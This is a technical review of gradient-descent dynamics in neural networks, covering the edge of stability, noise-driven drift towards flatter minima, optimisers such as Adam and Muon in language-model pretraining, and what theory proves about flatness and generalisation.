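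*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) shows that in matrix factorisation, with step sizes close to the largest usable value, the starting points from which training converges form a fractal region. Near its boundary, a tiny change in the starting point can decide whether training converges. Arbitrarily small sets of starting points also contain some that lead to minima of any sharpness and others that lead to a saddle point. But by the theorem of Ahn, Zhang and Sra, the starting points that lead to minima sharper than 2/η have zero volume, so a random starting point would almost never be one of them.

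*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that even when the weights do not converge, some properties of the learned function can approach a fixed distribution that does not depend on the starting point. Convergence could then mean that the network's average behaviour has stopped changing.

### SGD after performance has levelled off

With SGD, sampling noise can keep the weights moving even at a minimum whose sharpness is well below the stability threshold. In the trained image networks of Kunin and colleagues, for example, the squared distance from the start grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps. The exponent c is 1 for an ordinary random walk, larger if successive steps tend to point the same way, and smaller if they tend to cancel.

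To explain these measurements, Kunin and colleagues modelled the end of training as SGD with momentum in a quadratic bowl. They assumed that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian H. For momentum β and batch size B, the average squared length of a step is then

η²σ² tr H / (B(1 − β²))

where σ² measures the strength of the noise. They estimated σ² tr H from one run of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large image dataset. With this single estimate, the formula accurately predicted the step lengths in other runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum.

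The model also explains why larger learning rates can slow the weights' long-distance travel. With momentum, the weights move like a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. In steep directions they overshoot and swing back, so their movements partly cancel. At the default setting of η = 0.0001 and β = 0.9, this happens in directions with curvature above about 26. Raising η to 0.001 lowers that threshold to about 2.6, so more directions oscillate and c falls.

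The weights oscillate at a different rate in each direction, so Kunin and colleagues expect that the combined path never exactly repeats, contrary to an earlier suggestion that SGD settles into closed loops. They also plotted the path of ResNet-18's weights in a plane where the loss curved about six times as sharply in one direction as in the other. The weights spread about equally far in both directions because the noise was also stronger in the more sharply curved one, as it is with label noise.

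The measurements do not establish that the weights would keep moving away from their starting point forever. In a quadratic bowl, the weights eventually fill a region of limited size, and their average distance from the start stops growing. At the default settings, this takes roughly 1,000 steps divided by the curvature, so it takes very long in directions of low curvature. Ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 256 take about 50,000 steps, so the weights would still be spreading out along directions with curvature below about 0.02 when the experiment ended.

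The model also doesn't explain drift along an exactly flat direction. Noise proportional to the Hessian is zero in that direction, and a perfectly quadratic bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so there is no flatter region to drift toward. With label noise of constant strength, the drift described by Li, Wang and Arora stops where the trace of the Hessian has zero gradient along the manifold, although the weights continue to jitter perpendicular to it. Noise with a component along the manifold can keep the weights wandering along it indefinitely.

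### How far the theorems reach

All the convergence results above for full-batch gradient descent assume that the weights start near the manifold of minima, but real networks usually reach the edge of stability well before their weights get that close. MacDonald and Vidal believe that their results describe at most the last part of training at the edge of stability, after the weights have reached the flattest minima. The 2025 paper conjectures that progressive sharpening brings the weights close to the manifold from an ordinary initialization, but does not prove it.

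To tell which of the three regimes a training run is in, we would also need to know the sharpness of the flattest minima it could reach. For a product of L layers whose target has largest singular value σ, this sharpness is Lσ^(2 − 2/L), so the critical learning rate for three layers and σ = 1 is about 0.67. We have no such formula for a general network.

The three-regime theorems also require squared error. With cross-entropy, the loss may have no finite minimum to stop at. Gan points out that this happens in logistic regression, a simple classification model, when it can separate the classes perfectly. The sharpness then tends to zero as the weights grow, so it eventually falls below 2/η for any learning rate η. The bouncing then ends, but the weights keep growing.

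## Which cause moves the weights in real training

Noise, bouncing and a sloping valley floor can all act in the same run, but they lead to different predictions about when the weights drift and where they stop:

| Question | Noise | Bouncing | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does drift occur with full batches? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it occur below the stability threshold? | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Where does it end? | With label noise, where the trace of the Hessian has no slope along the manifold | Soon after the first stable minimum | Where the floor is level |
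| Does it persist once the network fits every example? | Only with label noise | Only while the sharpness exceeds 2/η | No |
| Does the loss drop when the learning rate decays? | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

We can't tell noise from bouncing by the drop in loss, because either can hold the weights above the valley floor. The "no" for slope after an exact fit applies to squared error, but with cross-entropy the floor can keep sloping after the network classifies every example correctly.

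### Full batches and exact fits

Full-batch networks leave the path of gradient flow once their sharpness reaches 2/η, so large steps can redirect the weights without any noise. The standard continuous model of SGD misses this effect. It adds Brownian motion B to gradient flow:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √η Σ(w)^½ dB

Here Σ is the covariance of the gradient's random error. With the full batch, Σ is zero, which leaves gradient flow, which never oscillates. Cohen and colleagues point out that gradient descent is a special case of SGD, so any general account of SGD must reproduce edge-of-stability behavior when the batch is the full dataset.

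Bouncing is not necessary for the drift either. In the two-weight example, label noise moved the weights to the flattest minimum at learning rates far below the threshold.

Label noise can keep a network drifting after it fits every example, and so can weight decay combined with normalisation layers, even without noise. An exact fit therefore ends the drift only if nothing keeps the weights moving across the valley.

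### Removing the steep part of each update

While the loss is still falling, one can remove the motion across the valley to test how much it contributes. Song, Ahn and Yun did this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025) for three small networks: a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a Transformer that classified sentence sentiment. They used squared error, 1,000 to 5,000 training examples and batches of 50.

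At each step, the researchers computed the k eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. After early training, these steep directions accounted for almost all of the full gradient's length. Once their average share of that length passed 95%, the researchers continued training in two versions. One kept only the part of each update in the steep directions, and the other kept only the rest.

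Updates restricted to the steep directions stopped reducing the loss, and over a long run the loss slowly rose. Updates with those directions removed reduced the loss about as well as ordinary SGD, although they had lost most of their length. The effect also appeared before the networks were close to fitting the training data, since training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and about 69% for the Transformer.

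A little noise is enough to produce this pattern. Song and colleagues illustrate it with the loss (1000x² + y²)/2. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley even though the weights are very close to the floor. The x component mostly undoes the last random displacement, and the lasting progress comes from the small y component.

Switching the digit network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000 confirmed the role of noise. The gradient immediately turned away from the steep directions, and it turned back towards them in the reverse experiment, which switched from full-batch gradient descent to SGD. These runs used learning rates low enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold.

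Bouncing gives the same result without noise. At η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent on the digit network reached the edge of stability, and its gradient then turned towards the steep directions. Keeping only the gradient's component along those directions again stopped the loss from falling, while removing that component did no harm. We therefore can't use the projection test to determine whether noise or bouncing causes the sideways motion.

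With momentum or Adam, less of each update lies in the steep directions, but updates confined to those directions still don't lower the loss. In full-batch training of the Transformer, momentum raised the average effective learning rate from 0.01 to 0.083 in the other directions and lowered it to 0.007 in the steep ones. Methods with a higher effective rate outside the steep directions generally trained faster.

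These results support the slope account of how the loss falls, but motion across the valley may still affect where the weights go. Updates along only the steep directions lowered the sharpness, and updates that excluded those directions raised it faster than SGD did.

The valley loss h(v)u²/2 from the noise account suggests why. At a distance u from the floor, the steepest direction tilts along the valley by about h′u/h for each unit across it. An update of −ηhu in that direction therefore also moves the weights along the valley by −ηh′u², towards gentler walls. This is twice the usual drift of −ηh′u²/2. The update that remains after removing the steepest direction moves them by +ηh′u²/2, towards steeper walls. (A sloping floor would add its own motion.)

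The experiments also leave slow, noise-driven drift largely untested. At the low learning rates, SGD and full-batch gradient descent followed nearly the same path. But the convolutional network and the Transformer trained for only 20,000 steps at η = 0.001, a fiftieth of the 1/η² steps over which Li, Wang and Arora predict substantial movement. The remaining directions also aren't all flat, since they include every eigenvector outside the top two or ten.

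### The edge of stochastic stability

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/η. At first sight this rules out bouncing, but each SGD step uses the loss on one batch, which can be steeper than the full loss in the direction of the step. Suppose a batch has gradient g and Hessian H_B. If its loss is approximately quadratic, one step changes that loss by

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀH_B g

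Averaged over batches, the change is zero when

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²] = 2/η

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, call the left-hand side Batch Sharpness. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mainly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there across a range of batch sizes and learning rates. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off below that, and at lower values for smaller batches.

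Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size mid-run, after Batch Sharpness had reached its threshold, made the loss spike and the weights move to a region with lower sharpness. The sharpness of the full loss had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η, so it could not have set the stability limit.

SGD jitters even when its steps are stable. If the curvature is fixed and safely below the threshold, a larger step or a smaller batch makes the jitter larger, but it soon settles at the new size. An unstable oscillation instead spikes and throws the weights into another region. Andreyev and Beneventano found jitter during most of training, but found these spikes only when they changed the step size or batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. In their networks, then, noise moved the weights across the valley from early on, and instability began to limit curvature later.

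### How noise lowers the final sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* explained how an oscillation of size x holds the sharpness near 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, add gradient noise to its equations. As before, α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, and y is the sharpness minus 2/η. If the noise along the steepest direction has variance σ², the average of x² follows approximately

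E[x²](next) = (1 + ηy)²E[x²] + η²σ²

For the sharpness to stay constant on average, E[x²] must equal 2α/β, exactly as without noise. Substituting this and keeping only the first power of y gives

y = −ηβσ²/(4α)

At this balance, noise supplies sideways motion that instability would otherwise have to supply, without increasing the total, so the sharpness settles below 2/η. With the earlier values η = 0.01, α = 25 and β = 500,000, a noise variance of 0.2 lowers the sharpness from 200 to 190.

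Liao and colleagues measured the effect on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200:

| Network | Batch size | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | Full | 207.8 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected, tanh | 50 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | Full | about 202 |
| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 |

The noise variance is proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, so the formula predicts that the gap between SGD and full-batch gradient descent is also proportional to 1/b. In the fully connected network, the gap fell as b^−1.27, which is close to the predicted b^−1. The test of the absolute size predicted by the formula was less conclusive because it depends heavily on how one measures α.

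An experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano suggests that variation in the Hessian from batch to batch matters as well as gradient noise. They compared SGD with batches of 16 against full-batch gradient descent with several kinds of added noise. Noise that randomly reweighted the training examples kept the sharpness well below 2/η, as SGD did. Noise of equal strength in every direction did not, and neither did noise that matched SGD's variance for each weight separately, although the formula of Liao and colleagues implies that any noise along the steepest direction should lower the sharpness somewhat. Andreyev and Beneventano also found no single power law that fitted the gap between the sharpness and 2/η across their networks.

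In the runs measured on ordinary image classifiers, the drift ends at a sharpness that depends on the learning rate and batch size, so training does not generally reach the flattest minimum. With small batches, training continues past the first minimum whose full-batch sharpness is below 2/η.

SGD and gradient descent can take different paths to the same solution. Wu and Braverman (2020), in *Direction Matters*, analyse linear regression with more weights than examples, at a moderate learning rate that later decays. Both methods converge to the solution with the smallest norm, but SGD approaches it along the large-eigenvalue directions of the data, where the loss is steep, while gradient descent approaches it along the small-eigenvalue directions. If training stops early, the remaining error therefore lies in different directions for the two methods. The result shows that sampling noise can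 change the path at practical learning rates, but it is not an example of drift towards flatter minima, because the Hessian is constant in this problem.

### Language models trained with Adam

Adam gives each weight its own step size, so sharpness has to be measured differently for language models trained with it. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling the weights to account for these step sizes. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, *Taming Curvature* (2026) puts the stability threshold for this rescaled sharpness at about 38/η.

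Eigenvalues take a lot of compute to calculate for large models, so Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, used a simpler test. They found the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, and divided 2 by that rate. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. The result measures curvature along the actual update, so it can be well below the sharpness.

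In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the rescaled sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Kalra and colleagues also applied their measure that takes less compute to saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B. Curvature fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of its 4-trillion-token training run and during a later stage on 50 billion more tokens. A decaying learning rate raises the stability threshold, so we would expect this rise if the model stayed near the threshold. The rise alone does not establish how close the model was.

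In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this distance directly in models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and added just enough upward curvature to cancel any negative curvature. They then simulated training on this approximation at several learning rates. If the simulation stayed bounded at rates below the actual learning rate but diverged at rates just above it, they counted the model as at the edge of stability. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

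Across more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, they found that the edge was common but not universal:

- **Batch size.** A small model spent more of its training at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences than with 256. Below a certain batch size, simulations after early training stayed bounded at every learning rate tested.
- **Learning-rate decay.** Models often left the edge when the rate fell. They sometimes returned as curvature rose, but after a large enough drop they stayed stable for the rest of the run.
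- **Very high rates.** At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated critical rate averaged only a tenth of the actual one, and such excessive rates led to a higher final loss.

The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, though after warmup the most negative was less than a tenth as large in magnitude as the most positive. The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, so these models were not on a manifold of minima, and theorems about motion on such a manifold apply to them only by analogy.

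Meterez, Nair and colleagues reached a different conclusion about small batches in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026). They trained a model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate separately for batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They then varied the learning rate and the batch size in simulations on a quadratic approximation. Small and medium batches put the model at an edge where noise dominates, and large batches put it at the deterministic edge that Cohen and colleagues described. They conclude that most language-model training occurs at one edge or the other, whatever the batch size.

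Meterez and colleagues argue that varying only the learning rate cannot distinguish these two forms of instability. This limitation does not fully explain why Cai and colleagues found no instability with small batches. The two groups also used different quadratic approximations, and Cai and colleagues set their learning rates by a scaling rule instead of tuning each one. Both groups agree that large-batch training at a high learning rate occurs near a stability limit, but the evidence for small batches is mixed.

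Meterez and colleagues also tested how well a fixed quadratic approximation of the loss predicts training. At every tenth of the run, they froze the approximation and trained on it for another tenth. When frozen at the halfway point, it predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the run, but when frozen at the 90% point, it did so for at least 8.4% at every batch size. The curvature of a fixed quadratic cannot change, so drift towards flatter regions seems to matter little for the loss over these late windows. But the learning rate was also low by then, and two models with the same loss can still be at different places along a flat direction.

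### Muon

Muon, an increasingly common optimiser for language models, replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied it in models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights, mostly without momentum.

In the 130-million-weight model, the curvature along actual updates stayed near the level at which an average Muon step leaves the loss unchanged, yet the loss kept falling over longer periods. The highest curvature among the update directions Muon allows was much larger and approached 2/η.

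On a one-dimensional parabola, successive steps that leave the loss unchanged exactly reverse each other, so the cosine between them is −1. In the 130-million-weight runs, successive updates were almost perpendicular, with a median cosine between −0.048 and −0.032. Larger batches made them oppose each other more. With momentum of 0.95, the median cosine was +0.712.

To find out how much of this came from noise, Chen and colleagues froze the weights of a tiny Transformer and compared updates from different batches. The cosine between these updates was small and positive on average, while the cosine between successive updates during training was negative. Random differences between batches can therefore explain why the updates are nearly perpendicular, while the movement of the weights makes them oppose each other slightly. A regular bounce between two points describes these runs poorly, even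 though their curvature is close to a stability limit.

They also doubled the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.08 at step 7,000 of a 130-million-weight run. At first, the average step raised the loss. After 1,000 more steps, the curvature along the updates had adjusted and the average change in loss was again close to zero. Once the learning rate had decayed, this run reached a lower validation loss than runs that had stayed at 0.04 or dropped to 0.02. The adjustment in curvature is what we would expect at the edge of stability, and the lower final loss fits faster travel down a sloping valley floor.

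## What can be proved about generalisation in simple models

A model generalises if it predicts well on data it did not train on. The generalisation gap is the difference between its expected loss on a new example and its training loss. In learning theory, a method generalises if this gap shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows. A small gap does not make a model accurate, since a model that always outputs zero also has a small gap.

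All points on a manifold of minima have the same training loss, so moving from one to another can only affect predictions on new data. In the two-weight network, those predictions don't change either, because the network computes the same function at every point on the curve of minima. But in the sparse-recovery model of Li, Wang and Arora, drift towards a lower trace of the Hessian leads to the correct solution.

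A proof that drift improves generalisation has to connect the curvature of the loss to the function the network computes. Experiments cannot easily establish this connection. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) notes that a correlation between flatness and generalisation does not show that one causes the other, though theory supports a link in low-rank matrix recovery and some two-layer networks.

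### Stable solutions cannot fit noise in one dimension

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained with squared error. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks, with at most one kink per neuron. The sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks measures the function's roughness.

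A kink in the middle of the data raises the curvature of the loss, because the neuron behind it is active on many examples and a small change to its weights alters many outputs. The neuron behind a kink near the edge can be active on very few examples. The theory therefore counts central kinks more heavily. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a kink at 0 counts about 800 times as much as an equal kink at 0.9.

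If R is this weighted roughness, the sharpness at an exact fit is at least 1 + 2R. Gradient descent can settle there only if the sharpness is at most 2/η, so

R ≤ 1/η − ½

For a function with a single kink at 0, this limits the change in slope to about 68 at η = 0.1 and 11 at η = 0.5. When the fit is not exact, the limit rises by an amount proportional to the square root of the training loss.

Suppose the targets at n evenly spaced inputs are pure noise with standard deviation σ. An exact fit has to zigzag between neighbouring points, which are a distance of order 1/n apart, so its slopes are of order σn. With about n kinks, its weighted roughness is of order σn². Gradient descent can therefore settle at such a fit only if η is at most of order 1/n², however many neurons the network has.

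With noisy targets and enough data, large steps make every minimum on the manifold unstable. They prevent overfitting by keeping the weights away from exact fits, rather than by selecting one that generalises well.

Qiao and colleagues also bound the error relative to the true function. If training reaches a loss no higher than the true function's loss on the noisy data, the mean squared error falls as n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the best possible worst-case rate for functions of bounded roughness. Kernel methods, which include networks in the kernel regime, cannot do better than n^(−2/3). With 1,000 times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 250 at the first rate and 100 at the second.

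The guarantee covers only the interior of the data, because kinks near the edges barely affect the curvature. For evenly spread inputs, this interior can be the middle two thirds. The theorem also doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss. If η is too large, the stable functions may be too smooth to represent the true function. In the experiments, the error first fell and then rose as η increased.

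### More inputs, other data and other losses

The result weakens quickly as the inputs gain dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) considers inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. With n training examples, the generalisation gap of stable solutions still tends to zero as n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). In 19 dimensions this is n^(−0.1), so halving the gap would take about 1,000 times as much data. For networks with small weights, such as those found with weight decay, the gap falls as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

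This happens because a high-dimensional ball has very many separate regions near its surface. A neuron that is active in only one of these regions responds to few examples, so it can have large weights without adding much curvature. Many such neurons together can fit noise. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering" and observed it when they trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples with ten inputs. At η = 0.9, the sharpness hovered around 2/η, but each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. In a run with weight decay and η = 0.01, it was about 0.055. These results show that stability is not enough to prevent overfitting. They do not show that large steps caused it, because the two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay.

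Real data often lies near a set of much lower dimension than the input space, and this can restore the guarantee. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the inputs lie on a collection of m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap falls at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate holds whatever the dimension of the input space.

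If all the inputs lie on a sphere, however, stability does not prevent overfitting. A plane can cut off a small cap around any one point of a sphere, so a network can use a separate neuron to fit each example. For any labels of size at most 1, the paper constructs such a network that fits them with sharpness at most 1 + 3/n, where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples the bound is 1.003, so gradient descent is stable there at learning rates up to about 1.99.

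Experiments with 50 inputs showed the same contrast. With noise of variance 1, a network trained on points from a sphere ended with an error of 1.02 relative to the true function, so it had learned the noise almost completely. A network trained the same way on points from 20 lines ended with an error of 0.07.

The loss function matters too. In Qiao and Wang (2025), *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, the network again has one input but learns to separate two classes. Logistic loss flattens as predictions become more confident. A network that outputs γ or −γ on every example, matching the sign of its noisy label, can have a sharpness of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). This tends to zero as γ grows, so arbitrarily flat networks can fit every wrong label. Qiao and Wang prove a nearly optimal generalisation guarantee only between the outermost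 inputs where the predictions remain uncertain, and they also assume that the network already generalises to some extent.

### A step size below which the network cannot learn a threshold

The theorems so far describe which solutions are stable. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) instead follows the drift and shows how it can produce a useful feature.

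In their task, each input has d coordinates with random noise. One coordinate also carries a signal, which the network must classify as positive or negative. A simplified ReLU network has one neuron for each sign of each coordinate and only three trainable numbers: an output weight for the positive neurons, an output weight for the negative neurons, and a bias b shared by all neurons. A neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds −b, so a negative bias filters out small, noisy coordinates. Training starts at b = 0, without this filter.

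Early in training, the loss is approximately

ℓ(A g(b))

where A is d times the sum of the two output weights, and g(b) is the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. The function ℓ is lowest at zero, so the minima form the line A = 0, with b free to vary along it. This is the valley studied by Ma and colleagues, with g in the role of their h, except that A takes much larger steps than b.

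The curvature that governs the steps in A is d²g(b)²/2. At b = 0 it equals d²/(4π), and setting this equal to 2/η gives a critical learning rate of 8π/d². The two sides of this value lead to very different results:

- **Below it**, A settles at zero and b changes only by an amount of order 1/d², so the neurons do not acquire a threshold.
- **Above it**, A bounces from one side of zero to the other. Each bounce lowers b, which lowers g(b) and flattens the valley, until the bouncing can stop. At η = 10π/d², for example, b ends below −0.087.

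For d = 200, the critical rate is about 0.0006. Ahn and colleagues trained the simplified network on 300 examples at several learning rates, with the same total training time for each. The bias barely moved at η = 0.00025 but fell noticeably at 0.0025. Test accuracy rose with the learning rate.

Bouncing clearly improves the network here, but the approximate loss treats both labels alike and contains no information about the signal. The bias falls because a lower bias makes the valley flatter, and the task happens to require a lower bias. The proof covers only this approximation. How a network learns the full task, where it must also discover the relevant directions, is still an open problem.

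### Sparse solutions with and without sampling noise

In other models, flattening the valley makes the predictions worse. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear model that multiplies each input coordinate i by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are weights. The network is called diagonal because it acts on each coordinate separately. As in the sparse-recovery model, most of the true coefficients are zero and many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly.

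Each coordinate has its own imbalance Dᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², which obeys the same kind of identity as in the two-weight example. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ, then

Dᵢ(next) = (1 − η²gᵢ²) Dᵢ

Gradient flow preserves every imbalance. If the imbalances are equal and very small, it ends near the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. If they are large, it ends near the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is usually not sparse. Even and colleagues proved that if training with finite steps converges to an exact fit, that fit is close to the one gradient flow would have reached if it had started with the smaller imbalances present at the end of training.

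Shrinking all the imbalances equally therefore favours sparse solutions. If some shrink much more than others, training instead minimises a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which penalises the coordinates whose imbalances shrank most more heavily than the rest.

Suppose three true coefficients equal 1, the rest are zero, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. At the start, when the model predicts zero, the squared slope of the average loss is about 1 for each of the three relevant coordinates and close to zero for the others. Full-batch gradient descent therefore penalises exactly the coefficients to be recovered. With one random example per step, the squared slope averages 5 for the relevant coordinates and 3 for the others, so SGD shrinks the imbalances much more evenly across coordinates.

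In experiments with 20 examples, 30 coordinates and three nonzero coefficients, larger learning rates lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverged. At those rates, full-batch gradient descent oscillated in the relevant coordinates, and their coefficients drifted towards zero until the sharpness fell just below 2/η.

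A rough calculation suggests that the measure of flatness helps explain why moving to flatter minima helps in one case and hurts in the other. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sharpness at a balanced minimum is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient, whereas the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the sparse-recovery model. Lowering the trace therefore favours sparse solutions, while lowering the sharpness favours solutions that spread the same prediction over more coordinates.

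The convergence proof covers only learning rates up to a limit. The results near divergence come from experiments, as does the observation that the first few steps largely determine which imbalances shrink most.

### Equally flat minima can generalise differently

Even when the task and the measure of flatness stay the same, a small change to the network can reverse the result. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) uses inputs made of d random +1s and −1s, where the label is the product of the first two. It measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

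For training they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. With one example per step and small steps, SAM tends to lower the trace of the Hessian, as label noise does. Their experiments had 30 coordinates and 100 training examples:

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest exact fits generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
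|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Bias in the first layer | No | No |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without a bias, a neuron that is inactive on an input x is active on −x, unless its weighted sum is exactly zero. It therefore responds to about half of all inputs and cannot single out one training example. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest exact fits then have small weights overall, and that their test error is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel-regime methods need on the order of d² examples for this task.

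A neuron with a bias can respond to a single example, because each input is a corner of a d-dimensional cube and a plane can separate it from all the others. A network with one such neuron per training example can therefore output the correct label on each training example and zero on every other input.

This memorising network is as flat as an exact fit can be. At an exact fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. The gradient has one part from each of the two layers, and for a given output, the sum of their squared lengths is smallest when the two parts have equal length. In the memorising network, they have equal length on every training example. The same is true of a network that is correct on every possible input and has only four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two coordinates. For d = 30, the trace is about 22.3 in both networks,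 so flatness cannot distinguish between them.

In the experiment with a bias, SAM reached a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse. SAM's performance on new data started getting worse after 4,000 epochs.

Simplified layer normalisation rescales the hidden neurons' outputs into a vector of length 1. If only one neuron is active, its output becomes 1, so the memorising construction still works and is still among the flattest fits. Yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even with the size of the first layer's weights fixed, which prevented it from lowering the trace simply by enlarging them.

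Something other than the final flatness must have led SAM to the better solution, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it. It may be the path the weights take. When the flattest minima form a connected set, as in the matrix factorisations of MacDonald and Vidal, the end point can depend on where training starts. Wen and colleagues used SAM rather than large learning rates in their experiments, so the results do not establish which solution large steps would have found.

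### Noise that removes neurons

Gradient noise can also simplify a network without driving it toward flat minima. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from two kinds of weight setting that SGD cannot leave. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias are zero, their gradients are zero on every example, provided the activation function is zero at zero. Two neurons in a layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical. In both cases, the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer.

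Near such a setting, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step roughly multiplies that distance by a random factor. The distance can then shrink to zero in a typical run, even if the setting is a maximum of the loss, as in the examples of Ziyin and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues derive a condition for this attraction from a continuous approximation to SGD. In one dimension, the noise must outweigh any push away from the point by the average loss. The strength of the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling the learning rate allows SGD to collapse onto a point where the loss curves downwards twice as strongly.

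Chen and colleagues show that this collapse can improve generalisation in a linear model trained on the outputs of another linear model. Unlike drift along a manifold of minima, which leaves the training loss unchanged, the collapse can also raise the training loss, because SGD may remove neurons that would have helped to fit the data.

A smaller set of possible weights can also help generalisation when training never settles. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes training at large learning rates by its attractor, the set that the weights approach over a long run. The paper proves that at the edge of stability this set has a lower effective dimension than the full weight space, and uses that dimension to bound the generalisation error. The bound covers all the weights that training keeps visiting, so it does not require training to stop at a flat minimum.

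## Whether large steps help real networks generalise

A common argument for high learning rates is that they improve accuracy on new data because they lead to flatter minima. Experiments most consistently support the claim that large learning rates lead to flatter minima. Large learning rates also often improve accuracy on new data, but this depends on the batch size and on how one compares the runs. The claim that flatness causes the improvement has failed most direct tests.

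### Starting above the threshold

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied learning rates that are already too high for the curvature at the first step. Their simplest model is a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and one training example, whose target is 0. If f is the network's output and λ its curvature, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

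f(next) = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ(next) = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In a wide network, f²/n is tiny at first, so λ barely changes. The starting curvature λ₀ then determines what happens:

- **η below 2/λ₀.** The output shrinks to 0 before the curvature has changed noticeably.
- **η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀.** The output grows until f² is comparable to n. The curvature then drops quickly, and training converges once it is below 2/η.
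- **η above 4/λ₀.** The output and the curvature both grow, and training diverges.

Lewkowycz and colleagues call the middle case the catapult phase. For example, with n = 1,000 and η = 3, the threshold 2/η is 0.67. If training starts at f = 1 and λ = 1, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 46 in four steps. Over the next two steps the curvature falls from 0.76 to 0.11. The loss then shrinks to zero, with the curvature ending at about 0.06.

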